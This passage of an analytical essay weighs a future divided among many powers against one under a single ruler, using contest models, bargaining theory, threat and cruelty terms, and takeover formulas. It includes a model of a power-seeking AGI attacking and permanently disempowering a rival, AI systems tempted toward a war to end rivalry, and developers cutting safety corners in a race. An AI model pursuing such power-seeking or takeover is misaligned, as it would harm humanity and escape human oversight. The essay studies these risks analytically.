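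Inequality between rivals usually reduces the waste. If one of two rivals must spend four times as much for the same military effect, Corchón's formulas give a loss of 32% when r is 1, compared with 50% for equals. The number of rivals also depends on what they could earn peacefully. When r is 1 and anyone can choose between joining the contest and earning a hundredth of the prize peacefully, ten rivals join. If they could earn a quarter of the prize peacefully, only two do. Good alternatives to fighting can therefore reduce c by reducing the number of rivals, even if weapons and values stay the same.

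The model assumes that rivals judge their chances correctly. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) shows that, with enough players, overconfident rivals can together spend more than the prize is worth. A long struggle may waste less than the single contest above. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that rivals who fight a series of battles never waste the whole prize if a finite number of battles can settle the contest.

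### What present-day conflict costs

World military spending was about 2.3% of world output in 2023, according to figures that Skaperdas and Vaidya cite. With well over a hundred countries, (N − 1)/N is close to 1, so in the contest model this spending implies that r times the contested share is about 0.023. For example, countries might contest 23% of everything with an r of 0.1, or 2.3% with an r of 1. Military spending would have to be about 23 times higher to reach the running example's threshold by itself.

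The 2.3% excludes the destruction caused by war and some spending on intelligence, veterans and military research. In a broader estimate cited in Skaperdas and Vaidya's review, the welfare cost of conflict averaged 8% of consumption across a large sample of countries over thirty years. The cost was about half of consumption for many poor countries, and at least 67% of potential welfare for Iraq. Losses above 53% have therefore occurred in individual countries, though the average was far lower.

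Both figures may be wrong for a world of powers run by superintelligent machines. Much of a rich country's wealth today depends on the skills and cooperation of its people, which limits what a conqueror can gain. An uninhabited galaxy has no people to resist or withhold their labour. Control of it could also be permanent, which would justify spending far more to win it than to win a province that might change hands again. But distance might make territory in space easy to defend, which would lower r. Present-day budgets also reflect nuclear deterrence, voters who want hospitals, and soldiers who can refuse to fight, and it isn't clear that any of these would still restrain the powers.

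### Why rivals can gain by settling

Rivals who can foresee the costs of a war have a good reason not to fight it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states that dispute $100. War would cost each $20, and each has an even chance of winning everything, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

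More generally, let p be the chance that state A wins, and let a and b be the losses that fighting itself would impose on A and B, as shares of the prize. If neither side likes to gamble, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b. This range has width a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Deadlier weapons therefore don't necessarily mean a higher c, since they raise the loss if war comes but can also make war less likely.

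Rivals that like to gamble may be unable to agree on any fixed split. Suppose each side values the square of its share and loses 0.20 on the same scale if they fight. An even split is worth 0.25 to each, while an even chance of total victory is worth 0.30 after that loss, so both prefer to fight. An agreed coin toss for everything would be worth 0.50 to each, so even these rivals have a peaceful option that beats war, as long as the loser accepts the result.

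Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might still fail to settle:

- They have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If both states in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because a weak state gains by pretending to be strong.
- They can't commit themselves to the deal. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a country that would win a war 60% of the time. Its rival could offer it 60% of the disputed resources, but those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest.
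- They can't divide the thing in dispute, such as a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, since states can usually trade one issue for another or pay each other. Mafia families have even used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are commitment problems too. A lottery can settle who gets the throne, but only if the loser doesn't go to war afterwards.

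Caring about a longer future can make commitment harder. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, note that longer time horizons can lead to conflict instead of settlement. Suppose two rivals share $100 a year equally, and each spends $15 of its $50 on arms, leaving $35. A war this year would cost each of them $20, including arms. Each would have an even chance of winning, and the winner would take the whole $100 every year afterwards without needing to arm. If they care only about this year, peace is worth $35 to each and war $30. If they care about the next ten years, peace is worth $350 and war $480. Disarming together would be worth $500 to each, but only if each trusted the other not to rearm. AI systems that expect to exist for billions of years may be tempted to fight a war to end all rivalry for the same reason.

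Having more than two rivals can also make war harder to avoid. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, models three states that know each other's strength and can make binding deals. When they are dividing up a good, some division always leaves all of them better off than war. But when they have to choose a single policy that affects everyone, there may be no policy that all three prefer to fighting, because each state has to prefer it to attacking either of the other two. In the historical data Gallop cites, disputes with more than two parties became wars 15% of the time, compared with 2% for disputes between two. Part of that gap probably exists because serious disputes attract more parties.

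Powers in space would find it easier to divide galaxies than to agree on a rule for everyone, such as a ban on creating digital minds that suffer. Agreeing on such a rule could be much harder because a power that cares about those minds can't solve the problem by keeping to its own territory.

### Whether advanced AI would make settlement easier

Better technology could reduce the problem of private information. Assadi suggests that states might use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A country might show that its nuclear forces would survive an attack without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors might reveal how determined a leader is, and AI negotiators might be easier to inspect than human ones.

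AI could also make information worse. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how smaller wars might draw in great powers. None of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between great powers, which they attribute partly to reliable communication and having hours to make decisions. Patrons could also restrain the groups they armed, or deny involvement. Autonomous weapons could shorten the time for decisions and make denial harder, while AI-made disinformation could leave leaders unsure what had happened. Kempkey and colleagues judge it somewhat likely that escalation from proxy wars will raise the risk of great-power war, though they say AI crisis-management tools could limit the effect. They don't estimate the size of the increase, so an assessor can't use their judgements to decide how much to add to c.

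To address commitment problems, countries could deposit large sums that they would forfeit if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. Assadi describes both ideas and explains how the second could go wrong. In 2015 a programming competition asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared to work properly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could identify an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

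Assadi argues that if superintelligent systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about what another system will do from its code than we learn about what a person will do from a brain scan. Showing each other their code may therefore not let them avoid this problem, though many people expect it will.

AI seems more likely to solve the information problem between long-established powers, which have time to build inspection systems, than in a sudden crisis between governments that have just acquired the technology. An assessor could therefore reasonably use a lower c for the distant future than for the first few decades, if the powers survive those decades.

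### Races for territory and technology

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) concerns a race to settle space. In Assadi's summary, agents that use resources for anything except copying themselves and claiming territory gradually lose out to agents that do nothing else. A small difference in effort is enough if the race is long. Suppose one group of colonists puts all its resources into founding colonies, while another puts in 90% and uses the rest for things it enjoys. If each generation's growth is proportional to what it invests, the second group will have 0.5% as many colonies as the first after 50 generations.

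This mechanism requires that nobody can enforce a claim to territory before settling it or limit how much others spend on the race, that descendants inherit their founders' strategy, and that the frontier stays open for many generations. If early settlers can defend what they hold, they can stop racing and use the remaining resources as they like. A group with good values could also race as hard as everyone else and start enjoying its territory only once it was safe. The loss would then be the resources it used up in the race, which could be a small share or nearly everything.

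Races to develop technology can waste value by making disasters more likely. In the best-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, AI developers can gain speed by neglecting safety. An example with two equal developers and invented numbers illustrates the basic mechanism. Winning safely is worth 1 to a developer, seeing its rival win safely is worth 0.20, and a disaster is worth 0. Cutting corners guarantees victory over a careful rival but carries a 30% risk of disaster.

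If both developers are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.60. A developer that cuts corners while the other is careful expects 0.70, so each is tempted to cut corners. If both do, each expects 0.42, which is 30% less than if both had been careful. This loss occurs even though a disaster would hurt the developers as much as anyone.

The incentive to cut corners depends heavily on how much the developers dislike losing to each other. If a rival's safe victory were worth 0.50 instead of 0.20, two careful developers would each expect 0.75, and neither would gain by cutting corners. The incentive also requires that safety work slows development, that the winner takes nearly everything and that the developers can't make an enforceable deal.

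The 30% belongs in c only if many powers survive this race and race again over each new technology, because a permanent winner would have no rivals left. With five such races, each carrying a 5% risk of destroying everything, the expected loss would be 23%.

### When competition changes what people want

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, but a group that preferred the old life risked losing its territory.

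Digital minds could change much faster, since people could copy and modify them. Competition might favour minds that work harder, or that fear failing at their jobs. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. The economy would keep growing while everything that made it valuable disappeared. All of this could happen without a war, so a forecast of peace doesn't rule it out.

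Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders, who could then ignore their competitors. A multipolar future has no world government, so only the other two could help. Suppose an assessor sees a 60% chance that coordination fails and, if it does, a 50% chance that defence is too weak to compensate. The chance of having neither is then 30%. If she thinks competition would certainly take over in that case and remove 80% of the value, her expected loss is 24%.

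The 80% is the hardest number to defend. Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be, and points out that today's world contains many good things despite being largely the product of evolution. He also gives examples of coordination without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving one spot along each day, and countries have jointly limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But the fishers could watch each other's boats, whereas a power might not notice for years that a distant rival was breeding more ruthless minds.

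### Combining the best and worst bargains

Instead of estimating each loss separately, an assessor can ask how often bargaining succeeds. The weighted-average model from a 2023 research fellowship, mentioned earlier, takes this approach and builds on unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. Let U_B be the value of its best case, U_notB the value of its worst case, and b the rate of success. The expected value is

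U = b·U_B + (1 − b)·U_notB

If we treat the best case as B, then U equals (1 − c)U_B. Solving for the conflict loss gives

c = (1 − b)(1 − U_notB/U_B)

The share lost to conflict, c, is how often bargaining fails multiplied by the share of value each failure destroys. If bargaining succeeds 80% of the time and failure leaves half the value intact, c is 20% × 50% = 10%. With half the value surviving each failure, even rivals who always failed to bargain would lose only 50%, so their losses could never reach the running example's threshold. If failure is worse than nothing, for example because someone carries out a terrible threat, U_notB is negative and each failure destroys more than 100% of the value.

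The translation works only if B is the best case. Even powers at peace might miss some good trades. Suppose perfect bargaining would achieve 0.60 but the assessor expects ordinary peace to achieve 0.45. If she uses 0.45 as B and takes c from the formula, she subtracts the missed trades twice. She should use either 0.60 as B with the c from the formula, or 0.45 with a c that covers only conflict.

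### Could rivals lose more than 90%?

*Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked readers of a forum for effective altruists in June 2026 whether multipolar worlds would compete away more than 90% of the value that would otherwise survive. In the running example, a 90% loss would leave the rivals with 0.06, less than a quarter of what the singleton achieves.

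Paolo Bova argued that in most models of AI races, competition destroys most future value, at least in the worst cases. Bova cited Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model as evidence that developers can race to the bottom on safety even when they bear much of the risk. Dawn Drescher agreed with the statement as strongly as the poll allowed, because she thinks astronomical suffering is much more likely with many powers and far worse than losing 90% of the value.

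On the other side, Ozzie Gooen expected reasonable powers to let smart AIs negotiate for them. He thought humanity might well lose 90% of the value by his standards, but he attributed this to people choosing the wrong things, which could happen with one power or many. That loss therefore lowers both B and S and shouldn't be counted in c. Another commenter, Zoe L, expected fierce competition at first, then either a dominant winner or more cooperation. If so, the high losses may not last long enough to affect most of the future.

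The poll is useful mainly for these arguments, because respondents chose to take part and the statement doesn't specify what the rivals would otherwise have achieved. The contest model allows a 90% loss, but when r = 1 this requires at least ten equal rivals who contest everything they own. Someone who expects such a loss without those conditions has to attribute most of it to permanent destruction, eroded values or outcomes worse than nothing.

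### Turning lost resources into lost value

Contest spending and most kinds of destruction are losses of resources, while c is a loss of value. The two are equal only on a linear view. If value is the square root of resources, losing half the resources leaves √0.5, or 71%, of the value, so c is 29%. If value grows with the square of resources, the same loss costs 75%:

| Resources lost | Value lost, linear | Value lost, square root | Value lost, square |
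|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 68% | 99% |

If value grows with the square root of resources, rivals would have to lose 78% of their resources to lose 53% of the value. The assessor also has to use the same curve for B and S, which may change the break-even loss from 53%.

An estimator should convert the resources left in each outcome into value before averaging. If value grows with the square root of resources, a certain loss of half the resources reduces value by 29%, but a 50% chance of losing everything reduces expected value by 50%, though the average loss of resources is the same. Converting the average loss instead would make a gamble on total war look no worse than a steady arms race that uses up half the resources.

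The table assumes that conflict destroys the same share of everyone's resources. In the running example, powers with good values hold half of all resources after trading and produce 0.50 of the 0.60. A war that destroyed only their half would leave 0.10, a loss of 83%, while a war that destroyed only the other half would leave 0.50, a loss of 17%. If ruthless powers fight better, the real loss will be closer to 83%.

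In one possible full estimate, ten powers contest a fifth of all resources with r at 0.5, so they spend 9% of all resources on arms. War destroys an expected 10% of what is left, and races waste 5% of the remainder, which leaves 78% of the resources. On a linear view, that is also 78% of the value. If competition then erodes 15% of that value, the rivals keep 66% and c is 34%, so in the running example the rivals still do better than the singleton. But if r is 1, the powers contest half of all resources, war destroys 20%, and competition erodes 30% of the value, then c rises to 71% and the singleton does better.

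## Including threats, cruelty and other outcomes worse than nothing

Arms spending, war, haste and eroded values can at most take away everything the rivals would have achieved, leaving a future worth 0. A threat can do more damage because carrying it out creates something bad. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat lots of animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she adds suffering to the world, and enough of it would push the value of the future below zero.

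Alice has to convince Bob that she would carry out her threat, even though hurting the animals would gain her nothing once he had refused. Technology might help. In a forum post about the essay, Will MacAskill describes groups that modify or commit themselves to produce things that others regard as bad unless the others meet their demands. The unbreakable contracts that would help the powers to trade could therefore also help them to threaten each other.

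### Adding executed threats to the model

An executed threat is one that somebody carries out because the other party didn't give in. Let h be the share of all resources that goes to executed threats. Let w be the harm that a unit of resources does when someone uses it this way, compared with the good it would do in its best use. If w is 10, one galaxy devoted to executed threats cancels out ten galaxies in the best possible use. The remaining resources produce value at the usual rate, so

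Multipolar value = (1 − h)B − wh

Setting this equal to S and solving for h gives

h* = (B − S)/(B + w)

The numerator is the rivals' lead at peace. The denominator is the cost of moving resources into executed threats, which is the good they would have done plus the harm they do instead. In the running example:

| Harm per unit (w) | Break-even share (h*) | Share at which the rivals' future is worth nothing |
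|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The first row covers threats that are merely wasteful by the assessor's standard, such as a threat to smash monuments that only their owner values. For these, the formula gives the same 53% as the basic model. When w is 10, each 1% of resources used to carry out threats reduces value by 0.106, more than a sixth of what the rivals would have achieved at peace. If 10% of resources were used this way, the loss would be 177%.

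Like the conflict loss, h is an average over possible outcomes. Ordinary conflict lowers its threshold further. In the more peaceful of the two full estimates above, the rivals lost 34%, which leaves them with about 0.40. With w at 10, they would then be level with the singleton if executed threats took up only 1.1% of all resources. But an assessor who based her conflict loss on the best and worst bargains, with a negative number for the worst, has already counted executed threats and should leave h out.

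### Which moral views are most exposed

MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons why bad things might outweigh good ones. Some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Others limit how much value good things can add but set no comparable limit on how much bad things can subtract. Finally, it may be an empirical fact that a given amount of resources can produce much more misery than joy.

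They then suppose that executed threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, and ask whether the future could still be mostly great, meaning worth more than half as much as the best feasible one. The answer depends on the view:

| Ceiling on value? | How the view counts bads | A mostly great future is... |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Subtracts them from goods before applying the ceiling, without extra weight | Likely |
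| Yes | Subtracts them first, with heavy extra weight | Unlikely |
| Yes | Scores them separately, with a floor at least as deep as the ceiling is high | Unlikely, and the total is zero at best |
| Yes | Scores them separately, with no floor or a far deeper one | Unlikely, and the total is probably negative |
| No | Without extra weight | Uncertain, because linear views may gain little from trade |
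| No | With heavy extra weight | Unlikely |

Separate scoring makes a view extremely sensitive to threats. On the version described earlier, one terrible star system among 10²² wonderful ones halves the value of the future. If executed threats used a millionth of those systems, there would be 10¹⁶ terrible ones, enough for the score for bads to reach its floor and cancel out the goods. But a future under a single ruler would also score close to zero if it contained a few terrible places. On this view, the better future is whichever is more likely to contain almost nothing bad.

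Subtracting the bads first penalizes harm less, up to a point. Suppose executed threats use 3% of resources and the other 97% go to the best use. The total stays positive, and probably close to the ceiling, until w reaches about 32. Above that, the future is worse than nothing.

Whether value has a floor is disputed. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that any meaningful floor is implausible, because a terrible future could always become twice as bad by growing larger. A view with a floor could also recommend adding vast suffering for the sake of a few good things, if it scores goods and bads separately and the world is already near the floor. Without a floor, however, a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one, which may imply that human extinction would be better than taking the risk.

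The same essay gives the worst feasible future an illustrative value of −1 on two utilitarian views and −10,000 on a third, which bounds value above but not below. In the model, a future in which every resource goes to its worst possible use is worth −w, so these figures suggest a w of 1 or 10,000. At 10,000, the running example's break-even share falls to about 0.003%. Someone who gives the three views equal credence would get an average w of 3,334 and a break-even share of about 0.01%.

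That average comes almost entirely from one view, to which she gives only a third of her confidence. It also depends on the same arbitrary choice of scale as the earlier average over these views. The formula is also only a rough guide here, because it treats value as linear. An assessor unsure which view is right should therefore calculate h* for each view separately before averaging.

### Threats that succeed

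If Bob gives in, Alice leaves the animals alone, but his resources now serve her values instead of his. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the right values may be less willing to make threats. Such people could therefore lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat.

In the running example, powers with good values hold half of all resources after trading, and everyone else achieves 0.20 per unit. Each 1% of all resources that moves from the first group to the second lowers the future's value by 0.008. If w is 10, using the same 1% to carry out threats would lower it by about thirteen times as much. Extortion would have to transfer 40% of all resources, or four-fifths of what the good powers hold, for the singleton to do as well. Even if the good powers lost everything to extortion, the future's value would still be 0.20.

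Successful threats can still lower the break-even share for executed threats. If extortion took half of what the good powers hold, the rivals would achieve 0.40 instead of 0.60, and the break-even share would fall from 3% to about 1.2%. An assessor can include this transfer by lowering B or by raising the conflict loss, but not both.

Giving in to a threat can be worse than refusing if it attracts more threats, even when it looks better in the single case. Suppose Alice threatens to spend 1% of all resources on cruelty unless Bob, whose values are good, gives her 5% of all resources. With w at 10, Bob loses 0.04 by giving in and 0.102 by refusing. But if giving in attracts two more demands of the same size, his total loss is 0.12, and he would have done better to refuse. Bargaining policies that resist threats would lower h. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based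 agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested a related way to make threats harmless, in which AI agents respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat to hurt the people they represent.

Threats could still occur under a singleton, since a world republic would contain groups with clashing values. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable. In the running example, with w at 10, executed threats that used 1% of resources under the singleton would lower S from 0.28 to about 0.18.

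### Cruel controllers

So far, the worst controller has been one whose projects are worthless. A controller could also want other people to suffer. Let k be the chance of a controller who produces an outcome worse than nothing, and let d be how far below zero that outcome is. These controllers come out of the group with the wrong values, so

S = pg + (1 − p − k)v − kd

If k is 1% and d is 10, S is 0.10 + 0.178 − 0.10, or 0.178. The break-even conflict loss then rises from 53% to 70%. If k is above about 2.7%, the singleton is worth less than nothing, and the rivals would be better even if conflict destroyed everything they had.

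Is 1% too high? Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the risk of a malevolent ruler deserves serious attention. They focus on four traits that tend to occur together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Hitler, Mao and Stalin all seem to have had these traits, and some of their cruelty went well beyond what holding power required. After the failed attempt to kill him in 1944, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film repeatedly. This is evidence that a ruler with nothing left to fear could still have a reason to torture people.

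Such people may also be more likely to reach the top. Machiavellian and narcissistic people often crave power, and their traits may help them get it. During a revolution or a violent struggle, someone who hesitates to betray or kill is at a disadvantage. Vetting might not identify them. Most studies of psychopaths use prisoners, so they leave out people who avoided getting caught, and a clever candidate can lie on a questionnaire. Leaders have also misjudged each other. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he himself wasn't wrong about Stalin.

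Althaus and Baumann caution that historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extreme ideologies may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev, did much less damage. Althaus and Baumann say they are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen the broad causes of long-term risk, and they call the evidence for this fairly weak.

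*What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's wellbeing, or to fail to value it. In the model, a ruler who doesn't care about others might have a v of 0, while one who wants them to suffer could have a large negative v. Only the second kind counts toward k. Suppose 1% of people are malevolent in the broad sense and are ten times as likely as others to become the sole ruler. About 9% of sole rulers would then be malevolent. If a tenth of those would devote the future to cruelty, k is 0.9%. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme.

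A ruler can also be cruel out of conviction. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanatical ideology among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It also reports a survey that counted respondents as endorsing eternal punishment if they said that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents gave all three answers, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The essay warns that many people answered inconsistently, that the samples weren't representative, and that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable. Few of these respondents would probably build a hell if they could, but the results make it harder to assume that only a sadist would want one.

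Even a ruler who did build a system of punishment might need only a tiny part of the universe for it. If he used a thousandth of all resources on punishment, with w at 10, and the rest produced the usual 0.20, the future would still be worth 0.19. An outcome of −10 requires a ruler who devotes nearly everything to cruelty, or a moral standard that gives suffering far more weight. With w at 10,000, using the same thousandth on punishment would make the future worth −9.8.

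The chance also depends on the kind of singleton. Althaus and Baumann think democracies probably select for more benevolent leaders, so k should be lower for an elected world government than for someone who seized power in a coup. k may also be lower for a machine, if Davidson is right that humans are more prone to cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from AI systems that faithfully serve a fanatical or malevolent person.

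### Which way negative outcomes push the comparison

Some of the many powers could also be cruel. Fanatics might permanently control 1% of the reachable universe, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that their neighbours might leave them alone, because attacking would be too damaging or because people thought it was wrong to interfere. North Korea has survived partly because it could inflict enormous damage on any country that intervened.

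On a linear view, the possibility of cruel rivals cancels most of the argument that a sole ruler might be cruel. If cruel powers hold 1% of the rivals' resources and do ten units of harm per unit of resources, the rivals achieve 0.494 at peace instead of 0.60. A 1% chance of an equally cruel sole ruler lowers S by almost the same amount, to 0.178. The break-even share for executed threats is still about 3%, as it was without cruelty. The risk of cruelty therefore favours the rivals only if sole rulers are more likely to be cruel than the leaders of separate powers, or if rivals would restrain each other's cruelty.

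Malevolent leaders also make executed threats more likely. Althaus and Baumann expect them to be less opposed than other people to making threats, and less interested in peaceful bargains. Fanatics may also be hard to bargain with, because people believe their threats more readily than their promises. A victim who expects a fanatic to break any deal has little reason to give in, so the fanatic may end up carrying out the threat. Malevolent people and fanatics therefore raise both h and k.

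Including negative outcomes can favour either side, because rivals may carry out threats and a sole ruler may be cruel. Here k means only the extra risk of cruelty under a sole ruler, beyond the share of resources that cruel powers would hold anyway. In the running example, with w and d both at 10, the rivals stay ahead unless h exceeds k by about three percentage points. With both at 100, the singleton needs a gap of only about 0.3 points. The more weight a moral view gives to suffering, the less the comparison depends on how well the rivals trade or how likely a good ruler is.

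We can think of h as the chance that any given galaxy ends up serving an executed threat, and k as the extra chance that it ends up serving a sole ruler's cruelty. Both are probably small, and nobody has measured either. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked deeply into threats and that little public writing exists, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely. Research on malevolent leaders relies on evidence from prisoners and a handful of dictators. With w and d at 10, an assessor could reasonably put h at 0.1% and k at 3%, so that the rivals achieve 0.59 and the singleton −0.03. It would be just as reasonable to put h at 5% and k at 0.1%, so that the rivals achieve 0.07 and the singleton 0.27.

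## Including the cost of taking control and the effect of time

So far, we have compared a world already under a single ruler with one already divided among rivals. But a government or company can only choose whether to try to centralize power, and the attempt might fail or do a lot of damage.

Let a be the chance that the attempt succeeds. A successful attempt costs a fraction k₁ of what the singleton would have achieved, and a failed one costs a fraction k₂ of what the rivals would have achieved. Trying is then worth

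a(1 − k₁)S + (1 − a)(1 − k₂)(1 − c)B

Not trying leaves the rivals with (1 − c)B. Setting the two equal and solving for the conflict loss gives

c* = 1 − aS(1 − k₁)/(B[1 − (1 − a)(1 − k₂)])

The square bracket is the share of the rivals' value that the attempt gives up on average, which is all of it after a success and k₂ of it after a failure. Suppose a is 0.5, k₁ is 0.1 and k₂ is 0.3. In the running example, the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.126 and the bottom is 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39, so the break-even loss rises from 53% to 68%. These are the results for other attempts, with k₁ still at 0.1:

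| Chance of success (a) | Failure costs nothing | Failure costs 30% | Failure costs 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 58% | 68% | 77% |
| 90% | 58% | 59% | 61% |

In the first column, the chance of success makes no difference because a failed attempt leaves the rivals exactly where they were. An attempt that will probably fail is therefore reasonable if failure is harmless, but if failure would ruin the world, the attempt is reasonable only if the rivals would have destroyed nearly everything anyway.

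### Merging and seizing

Every term in the break-even calculation needs a different estimate for a treaty that founds a world republic than for a coup that installs a dictator. Treaty talks usually fail, but little is lost beyond the diplomats' time when they do. A coup may be more likely to succeed, but rivals will fight it, and if it fails, they may end up frightened and heavily armed.

The two routes also produce different controllers. The democratic world state and the coup leader from earlier both had a p of 1%, but their v was 0.40 and 0.05 respectively. Say the merger has a 20% chance of success and loses 2% if it works and 1% if it fails, while the seizure has a 50% chance and loses 20% if it works and 50% if it fails. The break-even loss is then 36% for the merger and 95% for the seizure. Neither route offers the seizure's odds of success with the merger's low losses, so an estimate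 shouldn't combine them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists seven things the United States would have to get right if it raced to establish control over the world's AI development. Keeping a lead, overcoming technical limits, and turning better AI into a decisive advantage mostly affect a. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before, a is 51%. Avoiding war and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists affect k₁ and k₂. Avoiding misaligned AI and avoiding a power grab at home affect who ends up as controller, so they belong in p and v. MIRI considers such a project unacceptably dangerous, though its assessment is partly an argument for the alternative it favours, an international halt to frontier AI development.

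In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar says that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. An assessor who expects this would do better to model a small chance each year that control becomes more concentrated than to model an attempt to take control.

### What decides whether a first mover wins

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a model of one route to a singleton, in which the first power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI) attacks the second. An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers any target that hasn't finished preparing a defence. Each system first goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is acting on its own and is able to plan an attack or a defence. Three more lengths of time matter:

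- the lag, or how long after the first system's takeoff begins the second one's begins
- the attack time, or how long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack
- the defence time, or how long it needs after takeoff to prepare a defence

The first system can strike after its takeoff plus the attack time. The second is safe after the lag plus its own takeoff plus the defence time. If both takeoffs last equally long, they cancel out, and the first mover wins whenever

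attack time < lag + defence time

The leader therefore has an advantage even if defending is quicker than attacking. If the lag is 95 days, an attack that takes 100 days would beat a defence that takes only ten.

We don't know any of these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn guesses about them into probabilities. Someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long might give a single winner a probability of at least 92%. If the average lag is 15 days, the attack takes about 30 days and the defence takes about 3 days, the probability is about 0.3%.

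They tentatively think attackers have the advantage, at least when neither side has invested much. If an attacker and a defender each find one flaw in the defender's software, the flaws are probably different, so the attacker can still exploit theirs. A defender with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws is much safer. More AI projects would shorten the lag, while sudden jumps in capability would lengthen it.

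A leader that could win may still hold back. If it values victory at 1, being left alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.3, it needs a 43% chance of success before attacking is worthwhile. If failure would leave it no worse off than doing nothing, any chance is enough. Sanctions and retaliation therefore protect the other side even when its defences are poor. Doubt about who is ahead also protects it, because a system that may be behind has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals also makes it harder to beat them all. An attacker with an independent 90% chance against each of ten rivals has only a 35% chance of beating every one, and dividing its resources among ten attacks would lower that chance further.

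The model assumes that the rivals can't bargain and that they meet only once. It also draws heavily on computer security, where one good exploit can disable a target and one good patch can stop the exploit. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AGIs and humans would look more like a conventional war, so the inequality is a rough guide to whether one government could overpower the others.

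### Conflict as a yearly risk

The conflict loss has been a single number, but wars happen at particular times. Suppose many powers face a constant yearly risk m of a war that destroys everything, and the future's value depends on getting through T years without one. The chance of that is e^(−mT), so the rivals are worth B × e^(−mT). They are level with the singleton when

m = ln(B/S)/T

In the running example, ln(0.60/0.28) is 0.76. The break-even risk is therefore 0.76% a year over a century, 0.076% a year over a thousand years, and less than one in a billion a year over a billion years. By this reasoning, the rivals look doomed, because war will eventually break out even in a very peaceful world.

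But that depends on the risk staying constant. If it changes, the singleton comes out ahead only if the yearly risks add up to more than 0.76. If the risk is 1% a year for fifty years and then falls to zero, the total is only 0.50, and the rivals stay ahead no matter how long the future lasts.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes one way the risk could fall that far. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them can hold them indefinitely, and the balance of power may never change. Treaties enforced by AGI might also fix the balance between powers that live closer together. Most of the total risk would then come in the early decades.

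The formula treats a war in year 99 as destroying everything, as if all the value arrived at the end of the century. If value instead accumulates evenly over the century, a late war destroys only the last few years' value, and the break-even risk rises to about 1.8% a year.

The singleton can fail too. If its own yearly risk of total failure is n, the break-even condition becomes

m − n = ln(B/S)/T

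The effect of time depends only on the difference between the singleton's yearly risk and the rivals'. If a singleton such as a world government has a 0.5% yearly chance of destroying everything through civil war or a catastrophic mistake, the rivals can run a risk of 1.26% a year over a century and still do as well. If the singleton is at least as likely to fail as the rivals, a longer period never improves its position relative to theirs.

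### How AI could make a regime last

A singleton might fail by losing power, as regimes always have, without destroying the world. An assessor who expects this shouldn't credit or blame its controller for the whole future.

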